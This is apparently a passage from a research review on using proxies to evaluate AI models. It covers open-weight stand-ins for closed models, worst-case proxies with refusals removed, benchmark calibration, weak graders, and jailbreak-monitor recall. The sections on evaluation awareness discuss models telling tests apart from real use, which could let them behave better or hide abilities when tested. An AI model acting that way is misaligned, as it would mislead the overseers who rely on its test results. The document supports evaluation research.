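Labelling only the flagged cases gives precision but not the number of misses. Estimating misses requires labelling unflagged cases too, and misses can be rare among them. With a recall of 0.8, a base rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain only about four misses.

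A tester can instead deliberately collect or write 246 positive cases. This takes much less work, but the measured recall applies only to that mix of cases. MTK's recall varied so much between kinds of jailbreak that its average depended heavily on which kinds were in the test set. Measuring recall separately for each kind takes roughly 246 cases per kind.

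## Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed frontier models

Outsiders can label a closed model's answers but can't see the activations behind them, so many study an open-weight model and assume the closed one works similarly. How much of that assumption they can check depends on what the closed model's provider releases.

### What an outsider can check

| What the provider releases | What an outsider can compare with the proxy |
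|---|---|
| Text only | Whether both models give the same answer, and whether a change to the prompt flips it |
| Text and the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | How strongly each model favours an answer, and how much each part of the prompt contributes |
| Weights | Activations, and the effects of altering them |

The Claude and GPT-5 families belong in the first row. An outsider could estimate probabilities from text by asking the same question many times, but this is impractical when a model is nearly certain. Log-odds of 10 in favour of "yes" correspond to one "no" in about 22,000 answers.

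Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that a closed product may combine its language model with a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider adds to each conversation), filters, web search and other tools. If the product and an open proxy behave differently, an outsider can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the components around them.

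Closed products also change, sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by as much as 60% between versions dated three months apart in 2023. Chlenski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeat runs, but those results had a correlation of 0.925 with results from about two months earlier. Any measured agreement between a proxy and a closed model may therefore not hold later.

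### Agreement on the answer and on what drives it

Chlenski and colleagues, a team at Meta, measured how well one model stands in for another, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test set was BoolQ, 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt x they calculated the log-odds,

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false).

They then deleted one segment of the prompt at a time, usually a sentence, and measured the change. The *attribution* of segment i is

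Δℓᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without segment i).

A large positive attribution means the segment pushed the model towards "true". In this invented example, the question is whether people can cycle across a bridge at night, and the passage has three sentences.

| Sentence removed | Proxy's log-odds | Proxy's attribution | Target's log-odds | Target's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | | 4.2 | |
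| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 3.8 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| "Cyclists may cross it at any time." | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| "Lorries pay a higher toll after dark." | 4.1 | −0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Both models give "true" a probability of about 98%. The proxy's answer depends on the sentence about cyclists, and the target's depends mostly on the one about lorries, which implies that the bridge stays open at night. An auditor who used the proxy to explain the target's answer would pick the wrong sentence.

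Chlenski and colleagues summarise each kind of agreement with a squared correlation:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_proxy, ℓ_target), over all prompts;

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_proxy, Δℓ_target), over all segments of all prompts.

Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity are each the share of the variation in the target's values that a linear function of the proxy's values explains. Across 30 pairs of an open model and a model behind an API, the median was 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution fidelity, since it would still allow a value of at least 0.91 for any pair.

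Some of the 0.40 comes from deleting the question, which moves nearly every model away from its answer and so creates agreement even between models that use the passage differently. With passage sentences alone, the median for these pairs was 0.37, and almost none of that remained when the team shuffled attributions between comparable sentences. The median was only 0.13 when the team deleted single words instead of whole sentences.

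These figures are less informative about closed models than they seem. Three of the six models accessed through an API were large Llamas, which have public weights but needed more computing capacity than the team had, so half of the 30 pairs contain no closed model. The closed targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all well behind the current frontier. GPT-4.1 scores about 138 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158.

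The API also returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model was almost certain of "true", "false" could be missing from the list, and the team had to exclude that segment. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, this typically removed about a quarter of the segments, the ones on which GPT-4.1 was most confident.

The results also come only from tasks with a few fixed answers, and BoolQ is a favourable case even among those. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, the medians for the same pairs were 0.20 and 0.13. People mostly use these models for free-form text, which has no obvious equivalent of the log-odds.

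A cut-off may not carry over even when fidelity is high, because r² ignores differences in scale. On BoolQ, GPT-4.1's log-odds went beyond ±30, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed within ±10.

### Holding the answer fixed

Prediction fidelity can be high just because both models usually answer correctly. Suppose two models' log-odds for "true" average +4 on questions whose answer is "true" and −4 on an equal number whose answer is "false", with independent scatter of standard deviation 2. The pooled r² is (16/20)² = 0.64. But the correlation is zero among questions with the same answer, so an auditor cannot use the proxy's confidence to identify which of the target's "true" answers have low confidence.

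Real pairs fall between these extremes. For Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 on all questions, but 0.42 on those whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 on the rest. A November 2026 revision of the paper repeats the comparison for every pair. These are the medians for the 30 pairs of an open model and a model accessed through an API.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
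|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Most of the original gap disappears when the correct answer is held fixed. Attribution fidelity hardly changes for "true" questions because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels any constant difference between the two groups of questions.

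The reversal in the last two rows is harder to interpret. If both models are right and the answer is always "true", all the log-odds are positive, and halving a variable's range in this way tends to lower its correlations. Chlenski and colleagues present the comparison only as a diagnostic. The original headline, that models agreeing on *what* often disagree on *why*, was too simple, but the reversal doesn't show that models agree more on their reasons than on their answers. Attribution fidelity is moderate in every row, and the pooled prediction fidelity of 0.67 exaggerates how alike the models are.

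Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy. Across all 55 model pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the proxy that best matches a target's answers is usually also among the best at matching what drives them.

Changing the instructions produced much less agreement between models than deleting parts of the passage. On a harder set of 400 reasoning questions, the team replaced the system prompt with alternatives and compared how each model's log-odds shifted. The average r² between two models' shifts was 0.09. A system prompt optimised for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. A tester who tunes a prompt on an open proxy may therefore underestimate the closed model's best performance.

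### Looking inside the proxy

If the target's log-probabilities are available, an outsider can measure its attributions directly by deleting sentences from its prompts, without using a proxy. The main reason to use a proxy is to see internal activity, which is inaccessible in the target. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether internal activity in an open model predicts another model's attributions.

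The team began with *attention*, the weights that determine how much information a model draws from each earlier token. Researchers often treat heavily weighted text as important. Attention was very similar across the five open models the team ran itself, with a median r² of 0.90 when averaged over all layers, but it explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the attributions of models behind an API.

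That test was slightly unfair because attributions can be negative, while attention can't. The revision therefore also compares attention with the absolute size of attributions. On passage sentences, average attention in one model explained 14% of the variation in another's attribution sizes, or 11% after the team controlled for sentence length. Attention is therefore somewhat informative, but a poor basis for explaining an answer. The total change in the proxy's final-layer activations explained 42% of the variation, though it doesn't show which answer a sentence favours.

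Similar internals are therefore weak evidence that two models use a prompt in the same way. An auditor who compared only attention would have judged these models almost interchangeable.

### Which answers a proxy can explain

Average agreement conceals large differences between questions. The revision includes a way to find the questions on which a proxy is likely to be reliable, without any data from the target:

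1. Run the proxy on a question and delete each passage sentence in turn.
2. Measure how much each sentence supports the proxy's own answer. This is its attribution, with the sign reversed if the answer is "false".
3. Take the largest value, the proxy's *support* for that question.
4. Trust the proxy's explanation more when its support is high.

With Qwen2.5-14B as the proxy for GPT-4o, the same sentence had the largest attribution in both models on 82% of the questions in the top third by support and 47% of the others. In the top third, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's top-ranked sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Much of the success therefore comes from questions where the relevant sentence is easy to spot. The pattern held for all six models behind an API, and for Llama-3.1-8B as the proxy.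 Selecting the questions on which the proxy was most confident did not raise the match rate for any proxy-target pair.

The method works much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones. A passage often states outright that something is true, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text can't reveal. The proxy also can't be relied on to explain a closed model's mistake when it doesn't make the same mistake, and this is where an auditor would most want an explanation. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the most influential sentences for the two models matched only 40–49% of the time, even on questions with high support.

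### Arguments for and against open proxies

The most obvious reason to use an open model is that researchers can read its activations, alter them and see what happens. Michaelov and colleagues note that a downloaded model also stays the same, so other people can replicate an experiment years later, whereas a closed model may no longer be available. They advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible.

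Both arguments give reasons to trust findings about the proxy, but neither shows that those findings hold for the target. Michaelov and colleagues exempt research into deployed systems from their advice, such as studies of how a product affects its users. The same exemption covers someone who wants to know whether a particular closed model deceives people, because they have to test the product at some point. Testing a closed model can also show that a behaviour is possible, because one verified instance is enough.

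A third argument for using stand-ins comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that different models converge on a shared way of representing the world. If this is right, findings about one model's internals should often hold for others. The anchored probes that keep much of their performance when transferred between open models support a limited version of the hypothesis.

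Chlenski and colleagues think their results are evidence against the hypothesis. Among their open models, the size of the change in activations after a deletion agreed well (r² = 0.84), but the angle between that change and the direction that separates "true" from "false" did not (0.20). They conclude that models make similar predictions while their representations diverge. Their revised appendix weakens both parts of this contrast. Much of the agreement on size comes from deleting the system prompt, which disturbs every model, and r² falls to 0.60 for passage sentences. Attributions also agreed better than the angles did, so two models with different angles may still rely on the same sentences. The hypothesis also allows for looser kinds of similarity than a squared correlation can detect.

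The strongest objection to open proxies is that outsiders know little about the targets. A proxy and its target may differ in their training data, safety training, hidden instructions and tools, and researchers can't tell from the proxy which of these differences matter. They don't fully know the proxy either, because most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. A proxy might do well on a test because the test was in its training data, and a researcher would have trouble finding out.

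Some open models may resemble closed ones more closely because their developers train them on the closed models' output. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi believes that the Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K3, a leading open model, partly this way. Such training could make a model a better proxy, at least for the answers it copies. Attribution fidelity could help to show whether it also makes the two models rely on the same parts of a prompt.

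### How far behind open models are

A proxy may also be less capable than its target. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since closed models first reached the level of today's best open ones.

Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have a strictly higher score.

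Other estimates use different tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests of cyber skills by the UK AI Security Institute, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers an evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla estimate based on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results on narrower skills, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a figure for December.

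| Estimate by | Open model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, maths, abstract reasoning | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated network attacks | About 7 months |
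| Mozilla, September | Fitted trend | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Open models as a group | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

Part of the disagreement arises because some tests use public questions and others use private ones. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. For example, DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests it was closer to the older GPT-5. Public benchmarks can therefore overstate how closely a proxy matches its target.

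Other causes are harder to separate from this one. In the UK institute's tests, the gap is larger on long tasks than on short ones, but the institute treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. It also says its tests may slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune the set-up for them. Closed developers don't always release their best models, which makes the measured lag too short. Some of the organisations measuring the gap also have a stake in the result. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and The Decoder suggests that CAISI has a political agenda.

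Analysts also disagree about how well open-weight models do everyday work. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice and puts it about six months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more positive, arguing in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

A lag of four to eight months can correspond to a large difference in what models do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by the UK institute and CAISI on 41 known browser vulnerabilities. The leading US models reached the most serious level of exploitation on 20 of them, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. A researcher fitting a monitor to detect that level of exploitation would therefore have found no examples in Kimi K3's runs.

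The published lags also describe the best open models, which few researchers can run. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. On a widely used index of capability, the best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores about 23 points below. Experiments on activations typically use much smaller models than these, such as those with up to 14 billion parameters in Chlenski and colleagues' study, so the gap between proxy and target is usually far wider than the published lags suggest.

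### A less restricted model as a worst-case proxy

Developers have proxies that outsiders lack, including less restricted versions of their own models. OpenAI used one in 2025 while deciding whether to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The company compared the retrained model with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that lacked the usual refusals. This version was a proxy for the most that someone could get out of the public o3 by evading its safeguards.

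A worst-case proxy only has to be at least as capable of harm as its target, which is easier to justify when the two are versions of the same model. The resulting upper bound can still be too low if an attacker has better tools or methods than the testers, and it doesn't measure how often the public model would help with a harmful request.

Whether an upper bound is cautious depends on the question. The retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. Testing the most dangerous version of each model makes sense for showing that gpt-oss is also below that level, but it can understate how much releasing gpt-oss adds to what attackers can already do. If the public o3's safeguards work well, attackers get less from it than from the unrestricted version, so gpt-oss would add more than the comparison suggests. The comparison with other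 open models probably overstates what gpt-oss adds, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models as they had retrained gpt-oss and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

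## Calibrating capability tests on weaker models

Testers usually have records of how older, weaker models did on a capability test. They use these records to work out how hard each question is, to estimate a new model's score from its answers to a few questions, and to forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet. In each case the weaker models are a proxy for the stronger one.

### Estimating difficulty from a pool of models

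Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each question, or *item*, a curve that relates a model's ability θ to its chance of answering correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

- b is the item's difficulty. A model with θ = b has a chance halfway between c and 1.
- a is how steeply the chance rises around b. Psychometricians call it "discrimination", but here it describes a single item and not the ranking of cases by a classifier.
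- c is the chance of a correct guess, such as 0.25 with four options.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) fits this formula to language models, whose abilities range from about −3 for models that nearly guess at random to about 3. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Run every model in the pool on every item and record which answers are right.
2. Choose the values of a, b and c for every item, and θ for every model, that together make those records most probable. The scale has no natural zero, so the analyst fixes one, for example by setting the pool's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.
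3. Freeze the item values and give the new model some of the items.
4. Choose the θ that makes the new model's answers most probable.

Step 3 is a frozen transfer. It assumes that the curves fitted to the pool also describe the new model, including at ability levels that no pool model has.

### A new model above the pool

Suppose the pool contains three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1. A tester has two items with a = 1 and c = 0. Item A has difficulty 0 and item B has difficulty 1.5. The new model's true ability is 3, so it has a 95% chance of solving A and an 82% chance of solving B.

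| Result | Chance of this result | Most probable ability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither solved | 1% | No lower limit |
| One solved | 21% | 0.75 |
| Both solved | 78% | No upper limit |

If the model solves one item, the most probable θ is halfway between the two difficulties, where its chances of solving each item add up to 1. If it solves both, a higher θ always fits the result better. For example, the probability of solving both is 0.78 at θ = 3 and 0.96 at θ = 5. Therefore, no result gives an estimate near 3.

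Analysts often avoid infinite estimates by assuming in advance that abilities follow a normal curve like the pool's. If that curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability for a new model that solves both items is about 0.92, which is below the ability of the best model in the pool.

Adding items of the same kind reduces the standard error of θ slowly. When c = 0, each item contributes a²P(1 − P) of *information* about a model, and the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total information. A hundred items with a difficulty of 0 give a standard error of 0.20 for a model with θ = 0, but 0.47 for a model with θ = 3.

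Items that every pool model passes are even less useful. If their difficulty is −3, a model with θ = 3 will fail an average of 0.25 items in a hundred, and a model with θ = 5 will fail 0.03. Almost any strong model gets full marks, and a rare failure may only mean the answer key is wrong.

The pool's records don't determine the difficulty of items that every pool model fails, although these items look more promising. The probability that all three pool models fail an item is 0.73 if its difficulty is 2.5, 0.93 if it is 4 and 0.999 if it is 8. The fit keeps improving as the difficulty increases, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. If the new model solves half of a batch of such items, all equally hard, its ability equals their difficulty, which could be 2.5, 4 or 8.

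The 50% is still a valid measure of how the model does on those tasks, and testers can use the same items to rank the model against another new one. But they can't use those items to place it on the pool's scale. For that, they need items that some models in the pool solve and others fail, or they have to add stronger models to the pool and re-estimate the difficulties.

Difficulty also depends on who takes the test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian achievement test. It also describes a case in which the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90, on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. Assigning every item a difficulty of 0 would have produced an error of at most 2.

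### Estimating a full score from fifty items

Running a new model on a whole benchmark can be expensive, so testers often run it on a sample of items and use older models' results to estimate the full score. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. They split these models into *sources*, whose full results a method could use, and *targets*, for which the method could use results on only 50 items.

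The first test used a random 75% of the models as sources and the remaining 25% as targets. The second used the weakest 50% as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, which is like a developer testing a model that is better than its predecessors. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | How it estimates the full score | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
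|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Share of a random sample solved | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| AIPW | Predicts untested items from the sources' results, then corrects for its errors on tested items | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| GP-IRT | Combines P-IRT with weighted anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| P-IRT | Item response curves | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Weighted anchor points | Representative items, each weighted by how many others it stands for | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
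| Double-Optimize | Chooses the items and a linear formula together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Random search | Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor-point predictor | Representative items, with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Random sample with regression | Regression from sampled items to the full score | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | Fills in missing results from patterns in the sources | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
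| Lasso | Regression that selects at most 50 items | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

Random search was the best method for similar targets, but for stronger ones its error was nearly three times that of random sampling, which uses the share of randomly chosen items that the target solves. Testing four times as many items hardly helped, which suggests a systematic bias rather than sampling error. A likely reason is that the regression is fitted to weak models and pulls uncertain predictions towards those models' average. The item response methods did much better than random search for stronger targets, but no better than random sampling.

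The exception was AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), which measures its own errors on the target, much as prediction-powered inference does. It beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger targets. It reduced error by 12.6% on average, about as much as adding 15 items to a random sample of 50 would. With 200 items, the reduction was only 2.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats random sampling with twice as many items, even for similar targets. Their averages don't quite support this, because random search with 50 items had an error of 2.7 points, while random sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.3. But for stronger targets, doubling the random sample clearly works best, reducing the error to 3.1 points.

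The methods depend on similarity between models. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity by how often a target and a source were both right or both wrong on an item, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Almost every method except random sampling tended to have larger errors on less similar targets.

Later work found the same problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) used the weakest 50% or 70% of models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, on seven datasets. A simple average over a random sample did better than every other method except AIPW on two measures of error and two of ranking.

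New models may differ from older ones in more than strength. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts scores on unseen benchmarks from scores on five others, using methods fitted only on old models. On the HELM Lite collection, new models were less predictable than a random control group once the comparison removed credit for predicting only that new models are better as a group. The share of variation that one method explained was 0.31 lower for new models than for the control group, and the gap was similar for the other methods. Before that correction, the two groups had seemed equally predictable.

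### Errors that models share

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain why even a random sample can occasionally give bad estimates for a whole group of models. Models tend to fail the same items, so a sample that happens to be easy makes all of them look better. If testers draw k of N items and use them for M models, the average error across the models has a standard deviation of

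s = σ · √[(N − k)/(k(N − 1))] · √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M],

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results.

If 100 models each solve 70% of 1,000 items and 50 of those items are sampled, s is 0.6 percentage points when the models' results are uncorrelated and 3.5 points when their correlation ρ is 0.3. When results are correlated, adding models barely reduces s, because the term ρ doesn't depend on the number of models, M.

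A leaderboard based on an easy sample can rank models correctly but still show all of them above a safety threshold that some haven't reached.

Ling and colleagues propose drawing many random samples of test items and keeping the one on which a few reference models score closest to their average on a larger set. They report that this reduces error by 21.8% on average when the targets differ from earlier models in score range, family or release date. The reference models' scores can show that a sample is unusually easy for those models, but different items may be hard for a much stronger target.

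### Graders weaker than the model they grade

Older models can also grade a new model's answers, which reduces the number of expert labels needed. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the reduction is small when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades.

Their argument concerns a tester who estimates the share of right answers as in prediction-powered inference, from true labels for a random sample and the judge's verdicts on many more. Let ρ now be the correlation between the true labels and the verdicts. No unbiased method can make each true label worth more than

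1/(1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Each true label is then worth at most two, so the tester still needs at least half as many labels as without the judge.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. The judge rejects all the wrong answers but also rejects right answers to another 10% of the questions, so it is right 90% of the time and half its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used alone. The tester needs at least 556 labels to match the precision of 1,000 used alone, however many verdicts the judge gives.

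The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, checking a program against a test suite can be far easier than writing it. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, each label could be as informative as up to ten labels without the judge. Choosing which answers to label by category, instead of at random, can also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that at the frontier it rarely more than doubled efficiency over ordinary stratified sampling.

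In the experiments, the best possible gain was usually well below a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the gain from judges that gave plain verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Although these models are now old, the limit applies equally to newer pairs because it follows from the relation between the judge's accuracy and the model's.

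Without any true labels, a weak judge can reverse the ranking of two better models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and the tester uses its answers as the key. Both models also get those 80 right. Model A gets 5 of the other 20 right and model B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The key is wrong on those 20 questions, so a model gains a point there only when it is wrong too. Scored against the key, A gets 95 and B gets 85.

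### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers choosing training data for a large model can't test that model before training it, so they train small models on the candidate datasets. This works badly for reasoning. When a model fails nearly every problem, changes in its score are mostly noise. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at a set of maths problems as its training data grew, while larger models improved steadily.

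Their method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts a worked solution written by a frontier model. For each token it calculates

weighted loss = −log p_small(token) × w(token),

where p_small is the small model's probability for the token. The weight w is the frontier model's own confidence in the token, averaged over its letters and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A small model can therefore improve on this measure long before it solves a problem.

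Koh and colleagues tested rBridge in three ways, which support different claims.

- *Ranking datasets.* They trained models with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters on 25 datasets and predicted which datasets would give a model of 1.2 billion the best scores. They ordered 80.8% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The test used only two benchmarks, because others were too noisy at that size.
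- *Relating scores during training.* They fitted a curve from the 1B model's rBridge value to a 13B model's accuracy, using checkpoints trained on the same amount of data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 when they used the 1B model's accuracy. But fitting this curve requires scores from the 13B model, and the checkpoints used to test it came from the same training runs.
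- *Moving the curve to other data.* They fitted a curve from 1B to 7B on one dataset and applied it unchanged to models trained on another. They report low errors. This is the closest of the three to a real forecast, but there was only one new dataset.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use expert solutions to rank finished models from different families. They run a solution through each model once and calculate 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. They then combine these linearly into a score, choosing the weights to put models in the right order.

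The 18 models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the weights using four of six benchmarks and 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 on the other two benchmarks. The average rank correlation with true performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary prediction loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. The low figure for rBridge doesn't contradict Koh and colleagues' earlier results, because they compared models trained by a common recipe, while these 18 differ in design, data and later training.

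A rank correlation of 0.81 is useful for choosing between models but doesn't predict their scores. Outsiders also can't use this method on closed models, because it needs the model's probabilities for every token of the solution.

*Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate experiment that does predict scores. It fits a curve to a model's early benchmark results and extrapolates to later points in its training, over an 18-fold increase in computing power. The error was roughly half that of forecasts based on loss or computing power. The example illustrated in the summary shows a larger advantage, with an error of 0.3 percentage points compared with 9 for loss. In all these cases, the early scores came from the same training run, so the forecast didn't have to carry over from one model to another.

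Extrapolation of this kind often fails. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of the curves relating training scale to benchmark scores extrapolated reliably.

Language models can themselves forecast an AI agent's benchmark results. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a model receives descriptions of other agents and their success rates on a cybersecurity benchmark, then estimates the success rate of an agent left out. On three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well, so open models can help predict a frontier agent's results without attempting the tasks themselves.

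This is easier than forecasting a new frontier system, because with about 20 agents on a benchmark, nearly every agent left out lies between a weaker one and a stronger one, and the forecasters may have seen published results during training. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show why leaving out all the strongest agents at once would be a better test.

### Evaluation awareness and model size

Researchers have also used small models to forecast *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used. This could undermine capability tests, because a model that makes the distinction could behave better or hide abilities during a test.

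*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Chaudhary and colleagues, claims that evaluation awareness increases with model size according to a power law, across models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, the team used 203 pairs of prompts to find the direction from the average activations on deployment prompts to the average activations on test prompts. They measured how well this direction separated 400 other prompts, half of each kind, and recorded how far the AUC at the best layer was from 0.5.

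The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or measure of fit. It reports 15 models, but the four families in the main analysis contain only ten named ones. The team excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, on the grounds that their training data may have contained benchmark questions. A power law also can't hold indefinitely, because an AUC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

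In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including Qwen, using the same two sets of prompts. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt was a test, counting only usable answers.

| Model | AUC at best layer | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
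|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 52% |

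As model size increases, the AUC both rises and falls in Qwen but only falls in Gemma 2. With 200 prompts of each kind, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the decline in Gemma 2. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none. This weakens the case for excluding Qwen, though less direct contamination remains possible.

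Manek attributes the earlier trend partly to Chaudhary and colleagues having only one or two sizes per family. They did have only one or two sizes of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, but they tested five sizes of Gemma 3. Awareness may well increase with size in Gemma 3 and decrease in Gemma 2, in which case neither family's trend would reliably predict the trend in a third.

Neither study tests the forecast on a larger model. Manek's largest model has 32 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest in the original study. Even a successful forecast of AUC wouldn't predict behaviour, although Chaudhary and colleagues suggest using the law to forecast deception. The 1B Llama model had the highest AUC of the 11, yet it was right only 51% of the time when asked whether it was being tested, and 40% of its answers were unusable.

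## Evidence from wild animals and from monitors in production

Experimenters can measure how well a classifier transfers because they have labels for the target. Ecologists who put collars on wild animals and developers who run a monitor on real users' prompts have very few labels, because nobody can watch a beaver all night for weeks or read millions of conversations. Both groups therefore judge their classifiers by partial checks, each of which detects some errors and misses others. Rudd and colleagues call validation one of the main difficulties in this kind of animal research, especially in the field. Of the 361 publications up to 2021 that applied machine learning to accelerometer data, 11% gave no measure of performance.

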